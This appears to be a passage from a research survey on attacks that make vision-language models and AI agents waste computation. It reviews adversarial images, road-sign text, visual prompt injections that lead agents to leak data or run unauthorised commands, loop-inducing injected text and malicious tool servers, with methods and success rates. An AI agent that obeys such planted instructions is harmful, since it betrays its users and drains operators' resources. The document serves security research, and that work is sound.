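Gradients change only the picture. A program builds the prompt, up to 200 words long, from prepared descriptive phrases and from pieces of the model's earlier answers that contain enough new words. After each round, the team measures the energy used to produce a complete answer, and at the end it keeps the combination of picture and prompt that used the most.

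The main experiment tested five models on 1,000 photographs each from COCO and ImageNet. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B and COCO, the average response time rose from 4.61 to 24.03 seconds. To measure how much of the effect came from the image, the team also ran each half of the attack separately. The table shows energy use on COCO as a multiple of the normal amount.

| Model | Altered picture only | Altered prompt only | Both |
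|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 11.0× | 20.2× | 34.5× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9× | 3.4× | 5.8× |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.0× | 3.2× | 4.1× |
| InstructBLIP | 2.4× | 3.1× | 5.6× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 6.8× |

On every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the prompt alone had at least as much effect as the picture alone. JPPO's main results therefore overstate what an attacker who controls only the picture could do. Prompt length does not explain the effect, because a neutral 200-word prompt raised energy use to at most 2.04 times the normal level.

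JPPO also shows that an answer can be long without looping. Ni and colleagues counted an output as looping if it contained a block of at least 16 tokens three times, or a block of at least 32 tokens twice. At most 1.9% of any model's outputs met this definition, and none of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's did. An AI judge scored JPPO's answers 3.38 for usefulness, compared with 4.05 for normal answers and 2.91 for those from Verbose Images.

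### Why the headline factors are not comparable

The table below gives the white-box results, with the normal value before each arrow and the attacked value after it. RECITE's figures are for its word-repeating version on ImageNet, and the others are for COCO. Lengths are in tokens, except JPPO's, which are in words. A dash means the study reported no energy figure.

| Attack and output cap | Model | Length | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
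|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images, 512 | BLIP | 10 → 319 | 0.21 → 5.13 | 10 → 407 |
| | BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 0.39 → 7.97 | 16 → 322 |
| | InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 2.97 → 6.15 | 152 → 316 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 10.39 → 67.14 | 330 → 2,113 |
| LingoLoop, 1,024 | InstructBLIP | 86 → 1,002 | 4.91 → 57.30 | 429 → 3,152 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 → 1,020 | 2.24 → 32.94 | 430 → 7,091 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 → 798 | 1.84 → 15.24 | 445 → 3,840 |
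| | InternVL3-8B | 76 → 554 | 1.39 → 9.70 | 379 → 2,772 |
| RECITE, 2,048 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63 → 2,023 | 2.82 → 87.56 | – |
| | LLaVA-7B | 40 → 2,048 | 1.75 → 96.08 | – |
| | InstructBLIP | 39 → 2,030 | 190.95 → 1,154.76 | – |
| Hidden Tail, 2,048 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 → 1,543 | 2.72 → 49.39 | – |
| | MiMo-VL-7B | 324 → 1,831 | 12.87 → 73.23 | – |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 212 → 1,495 | 14.25 → 100.04 | – |
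| JPPO, 512 | BLIP-2 | 8 → 373 | 0.42 → 19.58 | 67 → 2,324 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 → 441 | 4.61 → 24.03 | 946 → 5,459 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 86 → 369 | 6.74 → 27.53 | 1,578 → 6,520 |
| | InstructBLIP | 50 → 251 | 3.68 → 17.58 | 618 → 3,476 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 53 → 385 | 3.80 → 23.64 | 791 → 5,379 |

The cap on output length accounts for much of the difference between studies. On 100 COCO photographs, LingoLoop drove Qwen2.5-VL-3B to the limit at every cap tested from 256 to 2,048 tokens, while normal answers stayed at 68 tokens. The attack therefore lengthened output 3.8-fold at the lowest cap and 30-fold at the highest. LingoLoop's 367-fold result reflects its 32,000-token cap as much as the image.

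The length of a normal answer matters just as much. JPPO's factor for response time was about nine times as high on BLIP-2 as on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the attacked Qwen answer still took longer. MiMo-VL writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its normal output is long. It had the lowest factor in the Hidden Tail study despite producing the longest attacked outputs.

The method of averaging can also change the reported increase in output length. Verbose Images reports a 7.87-fold increase on COCO, which is the average output length under attack across four models divided by the average normal length. The increases for the individual models range from 2.2-fold to 32-fold, with a mean of 16.7-fold.

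The studies also used different decoding methods. LingoLoop and Hidden Tail used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so chance never breaks a loop. Verbose Images and JPPO used sampling, which sometimes selects another likely token. Differences like these affect results even when studies test the same attack. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B and COCO, Verbose Images lengthened answers 3.1-fold in tests by Ni and colleagues, 3.9-fold in tests by Fu and colleagues, and 5.9-fold in tests by Rui Zhang and colleagues. Of the three groups, Zhang's allowed the longest answers and the largest changes to the image.

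Ni and colleagues compared LingoLoop and JPPO more fairly by running both on the same photographs, with greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens. These are the COCO results.

| Model | Input | Tokens | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Normal | 82 | 3.16 | 825 |
| | LingoLoop | 502 | 18.75 | 5,056 |
| | JPPO | 511 | 23.61 | 5,528 |
| InstructBLIP | Normal | 65 | 3.61 | 675 |
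| | LingoLoop | 495 | 34.23 | 5,002 |
| | JPPO | 393 | 28.13 | 4,414 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both attacks came so close to the length cap that the test cannot show which would produce longer answers without a cap. JPPO took 26% more time than LingoLoop but produced only 2% more tokens, so answer length does not explain the difference in time. On InstructBLIP, LingoLoop was clearly stronger, even though it changes only the picture and so has less control over the input than JPPO.

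### The cost of building each picture

The figures above do not include the attacker's own computation. On a single graphics processor, Ni and colleagues took an average of 56 minutes to build a JPPO input for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 minutes for a Verbose Images picture. JPPO took about 10 minutes on BLIP-2 and more than two hours on LLaVA-NeXT.

Each use of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B input adds about 18 seconds of processing. The attacker would have to submit it roughly 186 times to use as much of the victim's processor time as it took to build. For energy, the equivalent figure is about 35 uses. A higher output cap would lower both numbers because each use could cause more work.

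RECITE is much faster to build. Haoran Gao and colleagues report that this takes 15 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and that each use adds 85 seconds to the response, so a single request could take up more time than the attack took to build, if both timings come from similar hardware. RECITE is probably faster because it only compares the model's predictions with a short target, while JPPO generates a complete answer in each of its 200 rounds.

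The team also timed a comparable attack that searches for harmful text instead of altering a picture. Across four models, the search took between 29 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes, roughly 100 to 200 times as long as RECITE. An attacker can adjust colour values gradually by following the gradient, but has to replace words one at a time and test the result.

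## Tests on models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without the target's weights can craft an image on an open model and try it on the target, or query the target repeatedly and keep the image changes that lengthen its answers. It is simpler to write a request in the image that takes a long time to answer. In tests so far, readable text has caused the largest slowdowns, while faint pixel changes carried over from another model have had little effect on commercial services.

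### Images built on one model and sent to another

JPPO has the most favourable transfer results. Ni and colleagues built inputs on each of their five open models and submitted them unchanged to the other four. Response time rose in all 40 combinations of source model, target model and photograph collection, by 1.79 to 13.38 times. On average, the transferred inputs produced about half the increase that an attacker with the target's weights would have achieved.

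The table shows response time on the COCO photographs as a multiple of the normal time. The rows list the models used to build the inputs, and the columns list the models that received them.

| Built on | BLIP-2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46.6× | 3.7× | 3.3× | 3.4× | 4.7× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.5× | 5.2× | 2.8× | 4.4× | 3.8× |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.9× | 5.1× | 4.1× | 4.0× | 4.7× |
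| InstructBLIP | 2.2× | 3.5× | 2.7× | 4.8× | 3.2× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8.7× | 2.3× | 2.5× | 2.0× | 6.2× |

Inputs built on LLaVA-NeXT slowed Qwen2.5-VL almost as much as inputs built on Qwen2.5-VL itself. Similarity between models does not explain well how inputs built on one model affect another. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same language model, Vicuna-7B, yet inputs built on MiniGPT-4 had less effect on InstructBLIP than inputs built on any other source model.

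These inputs also included JPPO's text prompt, which any of the models can read. The transfer test did not test the prompt and the image separately, so the prompt may account for much of the effect.

Tests with pictures alone suggest that Verbose Images have little effect on models they were not built on. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested them on seven such open models, and answer length changed by between −7% and +18%. JPEG compression alone lengthened BLIP's captions by 29% to 36%. The comparison may understate the effect of Verbose Images, however, because *VLMInferSlow* gave them only 50 rounds of optimisation when testing them with full access to the model, while Ni's team used 1,000.

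LingoLoop, which also changes only the picture, transferred somewhat better. In its test, 200 images built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the average answer from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 195 tokens to 357, or 1.83 times. Verbose Images reached 310 tokens in the same test. But random noise reached 231, so part of the increase did not come from the optimisation. LingoLoop images built on InternVL3-8B, a model from a different developer, made the answers 1.5 times as long.

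JPPO's effect nearly disappeared on commercial services. In June 2026, Ni and colleagues sent 500 pairs of normal and JPPO inputs to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and another 500 to Qwen2.5-VL-72B through Alibaba's cloud service. They submitted each pair three times and averaged the results.

| Model | Median change in answer length | Cases above 1.2× |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.07× | 18.8% |
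| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.12× | 24.2% |

The share above 1.2 times is hard to interpret. Gemini's word choice is partly random, so two sets of answers to the same normal picture would also differ in length, and Ni and colleagues report no such comparison. The medians are better evidence of a real but small effect, though the longer prompt could have caused it.

The LingoLoop paper also reports a test of 50 pictures on two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o produced 22.7% more words under LingoLoop than under Verbose Images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 30.6% more. These percentages compare one attack with another, so they don't show how much longer the answers were than normal.

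### Searching by querying the target

An attacker can also estimate gradients from the outside. VLMInferSlow does this by adding random noise to the picture, checking whether the answer gets longer and moving the picture in the directions that helped. Wang and colleagues score each answer as

S = N − 0.5 × Σ 0.1^(N−i) × eᵢ − (0.1/N) × Σ Dᵢ

where N is the number of tokens, eᵢ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at position i, and Dᵢ measures how far the 100 most likely tokens at that position are from being equally likely. The second term puts nearly all its weight on the last few positions, where the model is about to stop. The estimated gradient is then

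g = (1/(2ηq)) × Σ μₖ × S(δ + ημₖ), for k from 1 to 2q

Here δ is the current change to the picture, each μₖ is a random noise pattern, and η sets the noise strength. The attack uses q = 5 patterns and their exact opposites, so each round takes ten queries. It runs for 500 rounds, or 5,000 queries per picture.

On COCO photographs, answers grew by 52% to 128% on four small models and by 47% to 79% on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4. The largest increase, 128%, was on a version of Flamingo whose language model has only 125 million parameters. The team did not test a commercial service.

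VLMInferSlow needs the token probabilities as well as the text. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because most commercial providers return them, but a service can withhold them. When the team scored answers by length alone, the increase on Flamingo fell from 128% to 64%. Length is a poor guide for this kind of search because many small changes to a picture leave the answer's length unchanged.

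The number of queries is a more basic problem for the attacker. The search produces at least 5,000 captions, while each use of the finished Flamingo image adds as much output as 1.28 normal captions. The attacker would have to submit the image about 3,900 times before its extra output matched the search's. On a free service, the search would be the larger burden and would look like an ordinary flood of requests.

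#### A search that needs only the finished answer

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for probabilities by making larger changes to a smaller area. The attack covers up to 5% of the picture with patches of random colour. It starts with 100 candidates, keeps the 32 that produce the longest answers, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Once a patch works well enough, a second stage makes it less visible while checking that the answer stays long.

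The average answer to a COCO photograph rose from about 400 tokens to 938 on Qwen3-VL-8B, and from about 240 to 1,022 on InternVL3-8B, just below the cap of 1,024. Response times rose 2.4-fold and 3.9-fold respectively. The paper gives the same Qwen figure for the first stage alone, so the figure probably comes from tests with the more visible patches.

Both models used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely, and neither had a repetition penalty. In InternVL3's attacked answers, 66% of the four-token sequences were repeats, up from 8%. A purely random search using the same feedback on length also drove Qwen3-VL to the cap for 63% of the pictures, compared with 96% for the full method. Qwen3-VL was evidently easy to push into very long answers under these settings, and much of the result does not depend on ChronoPatch's design.

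In the Qwen3-VL family, the search needed more queries to reach the cap on larger models, with the average rising from 312 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1,093 on the 32-billion-parameter one. With a limit of 500 queries, it succeeded for 92% of images on the smallest model and 36% on the largest.

Xing and colleagues then used at most 500 queries on each of three commercial services.

| Model | Increase in answer length | Response time compared with normal |
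|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 81.5% | 2.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 42.4% | 1.82× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | 2.29× |

This is the best evidence that a picture alone can lengthen a commercial model's answers. The result for Gemini is much larger than the 7% that Ni's team measured on the same model, which suggests that searching for an image on the target model works better than reusing one made elsewhere. But the two attacks also differ in other ways, such as that a patch can change its part of the picture by far more than JPPO's limit of 8 on the colour scale.

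The evidence is thin, though. The paper does not give the number of pictures in the commercial tests or the length of the normal answers, and a large percentage increase in a short answer adds few tokens. The response times also don't fit the earlier formula for a single answer, a + b × L, under which time cannot grow by a larger factor than the output. Time grew by a larger factor on all three services, most clearly on Claude, where 38% more tokens took 129% more time. Network delays or the load on the provider's servers may have affected the timings, so the token counts are more reliable.

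If the attacker used all 500 queries to make one picture, and each query produced an answer of normal length, the picture would have to be used about 610 times on GPT-5, or about 1,330 times on Claude, to add as much output as the search had generated. The search is still much cheaper than VLMInferSlow's.

#### Images that slow object detectors

*EO-VLM* is a black-box attack on YOLOv8, MaskDINO and Detectron2, which detect objects and do not write text. Seo, You and colleagues (2025) asked the image generator DALL·E 3 how to increase an object detector's workload, then had it add the suggested noise or dense objects to a picture. They measured the detector's energy use and tried new prompts until it passed a threshold. The vision-language model in the title is the attacker's tool, not the target.

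Power use rose by 44% on YOLOv8 and by 11% to 18% on the other two detectors. The largest increase in processing time was 50%, on Detectron2, but only from 0.20 to 0.30 milliseconds. Seo and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and gave no query counts. The attack is unrelated to runaway answers, because a detector has no end-of-sequence token to delay.

### Readable text that calls for a long answer

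Text in a picture avoids most of these difficulties, because a vision-language model has learned to read it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) measured how much a sign in a road scene can delay a robot that uses such a model to decide what to do. The attacker can place a printed sign or a screen in front of the camera but does not know the developer's prompt and cannot change it.

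Most text has little effect, so the team began with sentences that seem to require reasoning, such as calculations, moral dilemmas and requests for a step-by-step procedure. They placed each one in a road scene and computed

r = L_attacked / L_normal

where L is the length of the model's answer. In the example they work through, five single sentences gave values of r between 4.25 and 5.99, so even one well-chosen sentence can make an answer several times longer.

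A search program then combined parts of the best sentences into candidate texts. Each candidate had five parts, which described a situation, introduced a conflict, called for reasoning, set a format and requested a decision. The program checked about the first 32 tokens of each answer for words that had appeared early in other long answers, then fully tested only the most promising candidates. Testing every candidate fully would have been slow because the good ones produce long answers. In the worked example, the combined text made the model reach its output cap.

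Han and colleagues tested the finished texts on 3,000 new road scenes and three vision-language models, including models they had not used in the search. Every text slowed the models to some extent, and the largest increase in response time was 6.96-fold. When they printed the text and placed it in front of a real camera, the largest increase was 4.74-fold.

The result still matters because the same text worked on several models, and the attacker didn't need access to any of their weights. It also shows that giving the model a problem to solve can be enough to produce a long answer, even if the text doesn't ask for one. A person would notice the sign, but a robot may operate without anyone checking its camera images.

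Readable text in an image helps an attacker who controls only the picture, such as a road sign or a photograph on a web page. It gives less advantage on an ordinary upload form, where the attacker also controls the question and can type a request for a long answer. Such text can also steer an agent into taking further steps.

### Closed services and open weights

These results could mean that faint pixel changes are mainly a threat in the laboratory, since the measured pixel attacks offer little advantage over sending more requests to closed services. In the earlier calculation for a server at 80% load, an attacker sending ordinary requests had to account for 20% of all requests to overload it. If processing time grew in proportion to answer length, ChronoPatch's images would lower that share to 15% on Gemini and 12% on GPT-5. By contrast, an attacker who achieved the 6.96-fold slowdown of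 the strongest road sign would need only 3.5%. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the figures may not hold for the newest models.

The other reading is that the large white-box increases are the relevant ones, because many companies build free or subscription products on open models such as Qwen. An attacker can then build the image on the same weights, as LingoLoop assumes.

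This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer services than it may seem to. LingoLoop images made using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's weights lengthened that model's answers ninefold, but they lengthened answers from the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family only 1.83-fold. The attacker therefore has to know which model a service runs, including its size. The service may also resize images differently than the attacker did or ask the model a different question. Many companies also fine-tune an open model by training it further on their own data, and none of the transfer tests used a fine-tuned copy of the source model.

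Ni and colleagues treated Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a closed service and lengthened its median answer by only 12%. But Alibaba has released the model's weights, so an attacker could use them to build images directly against it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 144 gigabytes, six times the memory of the graphics processor that the team used for its main experiments. An attacker could rent larger machines, but nobody in these studies has shown that the attacks work as well on a model of that size.

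## Experiments on agents: instructions in images and chains of calls that do not end

An output cap cannot stop a runaway chain of calls. An image could set off such a chain only if it changed what the agent does next and then kept it from finishing. Researchers have tested these two effects separately. They have used images to change what agents do, counting leaks or unauthorised commands, and text to keep agents from finishing, counting steps, tokens or failed tasks.

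### Steering an agent through the screen

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and controls a whole computer, including its files and command line. A browser-use agent works only inside a web browser, where it can often read a page's HTML code as well as see the page. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *VPI-Bench*. They rebuilt parts of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, and placed readable instructions where an outsider could plausibly put them. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on the first three sites and as messages on the other two.

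In each of the 306 test cases, the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of the day's news. The planted text asked the agent to leak private data, take an unauthorised action such as deleting a file, or both. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had completed the planted task. Their majority vote matched human judgements 95% of the time. The table shows how often the agents completed the planted task.

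| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser-use, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

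The browser-use figures are weak evidence about the effect of images, because the planted text was also in the HTML and these agents could read it without an image of the page. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, completed at least 75% of the planted tasks on each of the three sites with pop-ups.

The computer-use results are better evidence, because that agent relies on rendered screenshots. Its success rates peaked at 51%. The gap between the two kinds of agent does not isolate the effect of the HTML, because they faced different test cases and Anthropic had also trained the models to resist such instructions and added a protective layer to the agent software.

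Sonnet 3.7, the newer of the two Claude models, followed the pop-ups more often than Sonnet 3.5 on all three sites. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in about two-thirds of the Booking.com and BBC cases. Both models seldom recognised attacks that arrived by email. Planted messages also worked when the agent encountered them late in a task, which matters for attacks that must act on an agent already at work.

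Agents followed a planted instruction more readily when it resembled their own task. In the email test, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, which already involves writing and sending messages, but only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to check one more page might therefore work well on a research agent, which already checks pages. Cao and colleagues did not test this, and all their planted tasks had an end point.

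#### A patch without readable text

An adversarial perturbation can also steer an agent, but under much narrower conditions. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a 700 by 500 pixel patch on a web page and let each colour value change by up to 32 on a 0 to 255 scale. They used full access to the weights of five open models to optimise a separate patch for each, so that the model would write a particular terminal command when given the screenshot.

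The commands served 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a network service. The team tested each goal on two kinds of page, with four harmless user tasks for each, making 120 cases per model and 600 in total. They recorded success at three stages: whether the model wrote the target text, whether the agent's software accepted it as the intended action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker wanted.

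| Model | Target text written | Action accepted | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Judged only by the model's text, UI-TARS would have appeared the most vulnerable, although no attack on it affected the computer. Some attacks failed because rendering, cropping and compression altered the patch on a live page. Others failed because the model wrote a malformed command, or because the agent typed a correct one while the wrong window was active.

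The patch also had to stay where the attacker had trained it. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at that position, but in none of 96 trials across eight other positions. This would make a long chain of calls much harder to sustain, because an agent scrolls and moves from page to page.

In some failed runs, the agents seemed to do unnecessary work, with EvoCUA often inspecting the page without acting and UI-TARS repeating clicks. But Liu and colleagues did not count steps, and they attribute this behavior to the models' own weaknesses as agents, so the runs do not show that an image can cause a loop.

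### How an agent decides that it is done

The second link depends on how an agent's loop ends. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to end it. Some agents ask the model after each step whether the task is complete. Others stop when the model writes a final answer or no longer requests a tool. A third group relies on a check outside the model, such as a test that new code must pass or a person's approval. The outside check is the hardest to manipulate, but it is available only where somebody can verify the result.

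In the other two arrangements, the model judges its progress from everything in its context, including the user's request and the web pages, files and tool results that the agent has collected. If a web page contains a line stating that the research covers only 60% of the topic, the model may treat it as information about its own progress.

The attacker therefore only has to make finished work look unfinished, without replacing the user's task or asking for anything forbidden. An attacker's request for more thoroughness is also hard to tell from a legitimate one, since many users want their agents to check sources.

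### Early tests counted failures

In *Breaking Agents* (2024), Zhang, Tan and colleagues were among the first to try to trap agents in loops. They used an emulator in which one language model simulated the tools and another acted as the agent. Across 144 tasks, agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of the time without the attack. When the researchers added to the user's request an instruction to keep repeating the previous action, the failure rate rose to 59.4%. The same attack raised the rate from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

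These figures are for attacks in which the attacker writes part of the user's own request. The team also tested attacks through outside content, which are closer to an attack through an image on a web page. It ran these tests on two working agents, one that handled Gmail messages and one that analysed data files.

| Where the attacker put the instruction | Gmail agent | Data-file agent |
|---|---|---|
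| Loop instruction in the user's request | 90% | 85% |
| Loop instruction in an email or data file | 20% | 0% |
| Instruction to take one wrong action, in an email or data file | 60% | 0% |

An email was three times as likely to make the Gmail agent take a single wrong action as to send it into a loop. This is a reason not to apply VPI-Bench's success rates directly to runaway chains, since an agent that obeys one planted command may still finish its task.

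*Breaking Agents* also measured failure rather than resource use. An agent that repeats itself until it reaches its step limit uses more resources than usual, but one that becomes confused and stops early may use fewer.

### Making finished work look unfinished

LoopTrap measured the length of each run. Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require several steps and tool use. They put the attack text in the content that the tools returned, which came from a simulation rather than real websites.

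The team wrote ten kinds of injection, which work in four ways:

- **False progress reports.** The text sets a coverage target that keeps moving, adds further phases to the work, or describes the task as almost complete.
- **Pressure to continue.** It imitates an official order to verify everything, points to the effort already spent, or appeals to what experts supposedly do.
- **Changes to the task's structure.** It asks for checks on the checks, or makes each part of the answer depend on another part.
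- **Artificial rewards.** It praises the agent for going on, or gives its work a low score to improve.

These texts raised the average number of steps to 2.33 times normal when used as fixed templates. The LoopTrap program tailored them to the agent and the task. It first ran the agent on four trivial questions, with and without an injection, to find which kinds of pressure made the agent work longer. It then wrote texts that mentioned the subject of the real task, and revised those that failed.

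The tailored attacks raised the average number of steps to 3.57 times normal, with a maximum of 25 times. They at least doubled run length in 86.3% of agent-task combinations. Average increases ranged from 2.49 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31 times on Gemini 3 Pro.

One question was which two countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have the capitals farthest apart. GPT-4o normally needed six steps to answer it. A generic demand for better coverage added only one step. The tailored text divided the work into plausible phases, such as measuring the distance between every pair of capitals and verifying the results. The agent then searched several websites for a table of distances, gave up, calculated the distances from coordinates and reached the same answer after 24 steps.

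In a second example, on baseball statistics, the run grew from four steps to ten. Both agents finished and gave the same answers as they did with the ineffective generic text, so these examples show long detours rather than endless loops. The experiments also limited the number of steps, which may have cut some of the longest runs short.

#### Why open-ended tasks are more vulnerable

A model can often confirm the answer to a calculation, after which a demand for further checking has less effect. Research on a historical event has no clear end point, since another source could always add something. In the LoopTrap tests, false official orders lengthened technology tasks 3.58-fold but mathematical tasks only 1.68-fold. History questions were the most vulnerable overall.

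Xu and colleagues name scientific research among the vulnerable open-ended tasks, yet praise lengthened work on science questions only 1.68-fold, compared with 3.71-fold for history. GAIA is also a limited test of whether open-ended tasks are more vulnerable, because each of its questions has a definite answer. A request for a market report or a literature review has a much less definite end point, so it could be more vulnerable than any task in this study.

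#### How reliable the LoopTrap figures are

After each failure, the attack program received a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which it used to improve the next attempt. A real attacker who plants text on a web page would not normally see that record, and would have to practise on their own copy of a similar agent.

Some of the numbers are also more regular than separate measurements would normally be. On all eight models, the increase in steps from false official orders is 1.15 times the increase from appeals to expert practice. Across all 48 combinations of model and attack method, the increase in tokens is 1.10 times the increase in steps. The paper's text also contradicts one of its tables on which models the fixed templates affected most and least.

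The averages therefore need confirmation from another team, and the reported 3.93-fold increase in tokens adds little beyond the figure for steps. The step-by-step records are better evidence for the mechanism, because in them the agents treat the planted phases and checks as part of their work.

### A tool that withholds the answer

An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools can do much more. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers, the programs that run tools for the agent. The malicious server withholds the real result until the agent has made a set number of calls. In each call, the model must write out a long, useless sequence in full. If it shortens the sequence, the server requests the call again. After the last call, the server returns the correct result and the agent completes the user's task.

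The output cap applies to each model call, so chaining calls multiplies the number of tokens an agent can write. In the experiments, the cap was 16,384 tokens per call and the budget was about six tool calls, so the agent could write nearly 100,000 tokens for one question. An automated search refined the server's wording so that agents followed the procedure more reliably.

The largest increase was on Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87, or 658 times as many. In 78.2% of cases, the attack lengthened the run and the agent still solved the task correctly. The normal success rate was 83.8%. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost $2.86.

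The attack increased energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. Peak use of the key-value cache rose from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%. Other users would notice the attack as well, because the throughput of ordinary requests that the team ran on the same machine fell by about half.

These experiments used only text and ran on a controlled copy of an agent with simulated tool results. An image alone could not reproduce the attack, because it cannot hold back a result or check what the agent has written. An attacker who runs a website might come closer by spreading the requested information over many pages, each with an image that directs the agent to the next. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

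### Why a huge factor can mean a small bill

Zhang, Xia and colleagues found the largest amplification factor in this group, 14,293-fold, in the 243 runs of their denial-of-wallet study. No session that they could price cost more than $3.404. The factor is an agent's total input divided by the input of its first call, so it depends heavily on the length of that call.

If the first call contains 100 tokens, a factor of 14,293 means about 1.43 million input tokens, which cost $2.86 at $2 per million. The same total would be a factor of only 143 if the first call contained 10,000 tokens, as it might in an agent with lengthy standing instructions.

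Normal sessions also have high factors by this measure, because any agent that makes several calls rereads its history. The table shows the median factor in normal sessions and under the study's simplest attack, in which the agent receives padded results and a request to continue.

| Model family | Normal sessions | Simplest attack | Attack compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778.3 | 162× |
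| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 106.7 | 3.0× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 0.9× |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 4,336.6 | 183× |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,599.8 | 65× |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 833.9 | 834× |

The final column is a rough guide because the normal sessions used a different task. Qwen's value of 1.0 means a typical normal session added no input after the first call, which makes its ratio look especially high. On Llama, the attack typically accumulated slightly less input than normal work because the agent soon stopped.

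Most of the added cost came from extra steps. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared attacked and normal sessions that both had four steps, the attack raised the cost by at most 31%. Across the models and attack types, the factor by which the cost increased closely tracked the average number of turns.

Without caching, even a 3.6-fold increase in steps could cost more than the session that reached $3.404. The example agent from the earlier calculations has a 2,000-token prompt and adds 1,500 tokens per result. If a LoopTrap attack extended its work from 10 calls to 36, the input would grow from 87,500 tokens to about 1.02 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, the cost would rise from $0.70 to $8.14 without caching, or from $0.17 to $0.74 with full caching.

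A single user can tolerate these costs, but they become serious when the attack reaches many sessions, for example through a popular web page or a tool that thousands of agents use. A thousand sessions at $3.40 each would cost $3,400, and the attacker would have to prepare the content only once.

### Spread from one agent to another

Agents that exchange messages or files could pass an attack on to one another. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept a store of images that it could use in later conversations. After the team placed one adversarial image in one agent's store, the image spread to almost all the others and made them produce harmful text.

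Such growth is exponential at first. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, one affected agent would become more than a million after 20 rounds. Gu and colleagues tracked the share of agents affected but not the amount of computation. The spread did not necessarily increase computation, because the agents would have chatted anyway.

*CORBA*, which Zhou, Li and colleagues published in 2026, directly targets resource use, but through text. Its message leads an agent to forward the message to its neighbours and keep repeating an unproductive task, which blocks more and more agents from useful work. The team tested it on AutoGen and CAMEL, two programs for building multi-agent systems.

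*Agent Smith* shows that an attack can spread between agents through an image, and *CORBA* shows that a spreading attack can also consume resources. Neither experiment tested a combined attack, which would need an image that still works after being copied and resized between agents and that makes each agent keep consuming resources.

### How far the evidence carries over to images

None of these experiments shows an image causing a runaway chain of calls. The closest result is the road-sign test by Han and colleagues, in which readable text in a picture made a model's answer take up to seven times as long. The delay occurred within a single answer, and the robot made no extra calls.

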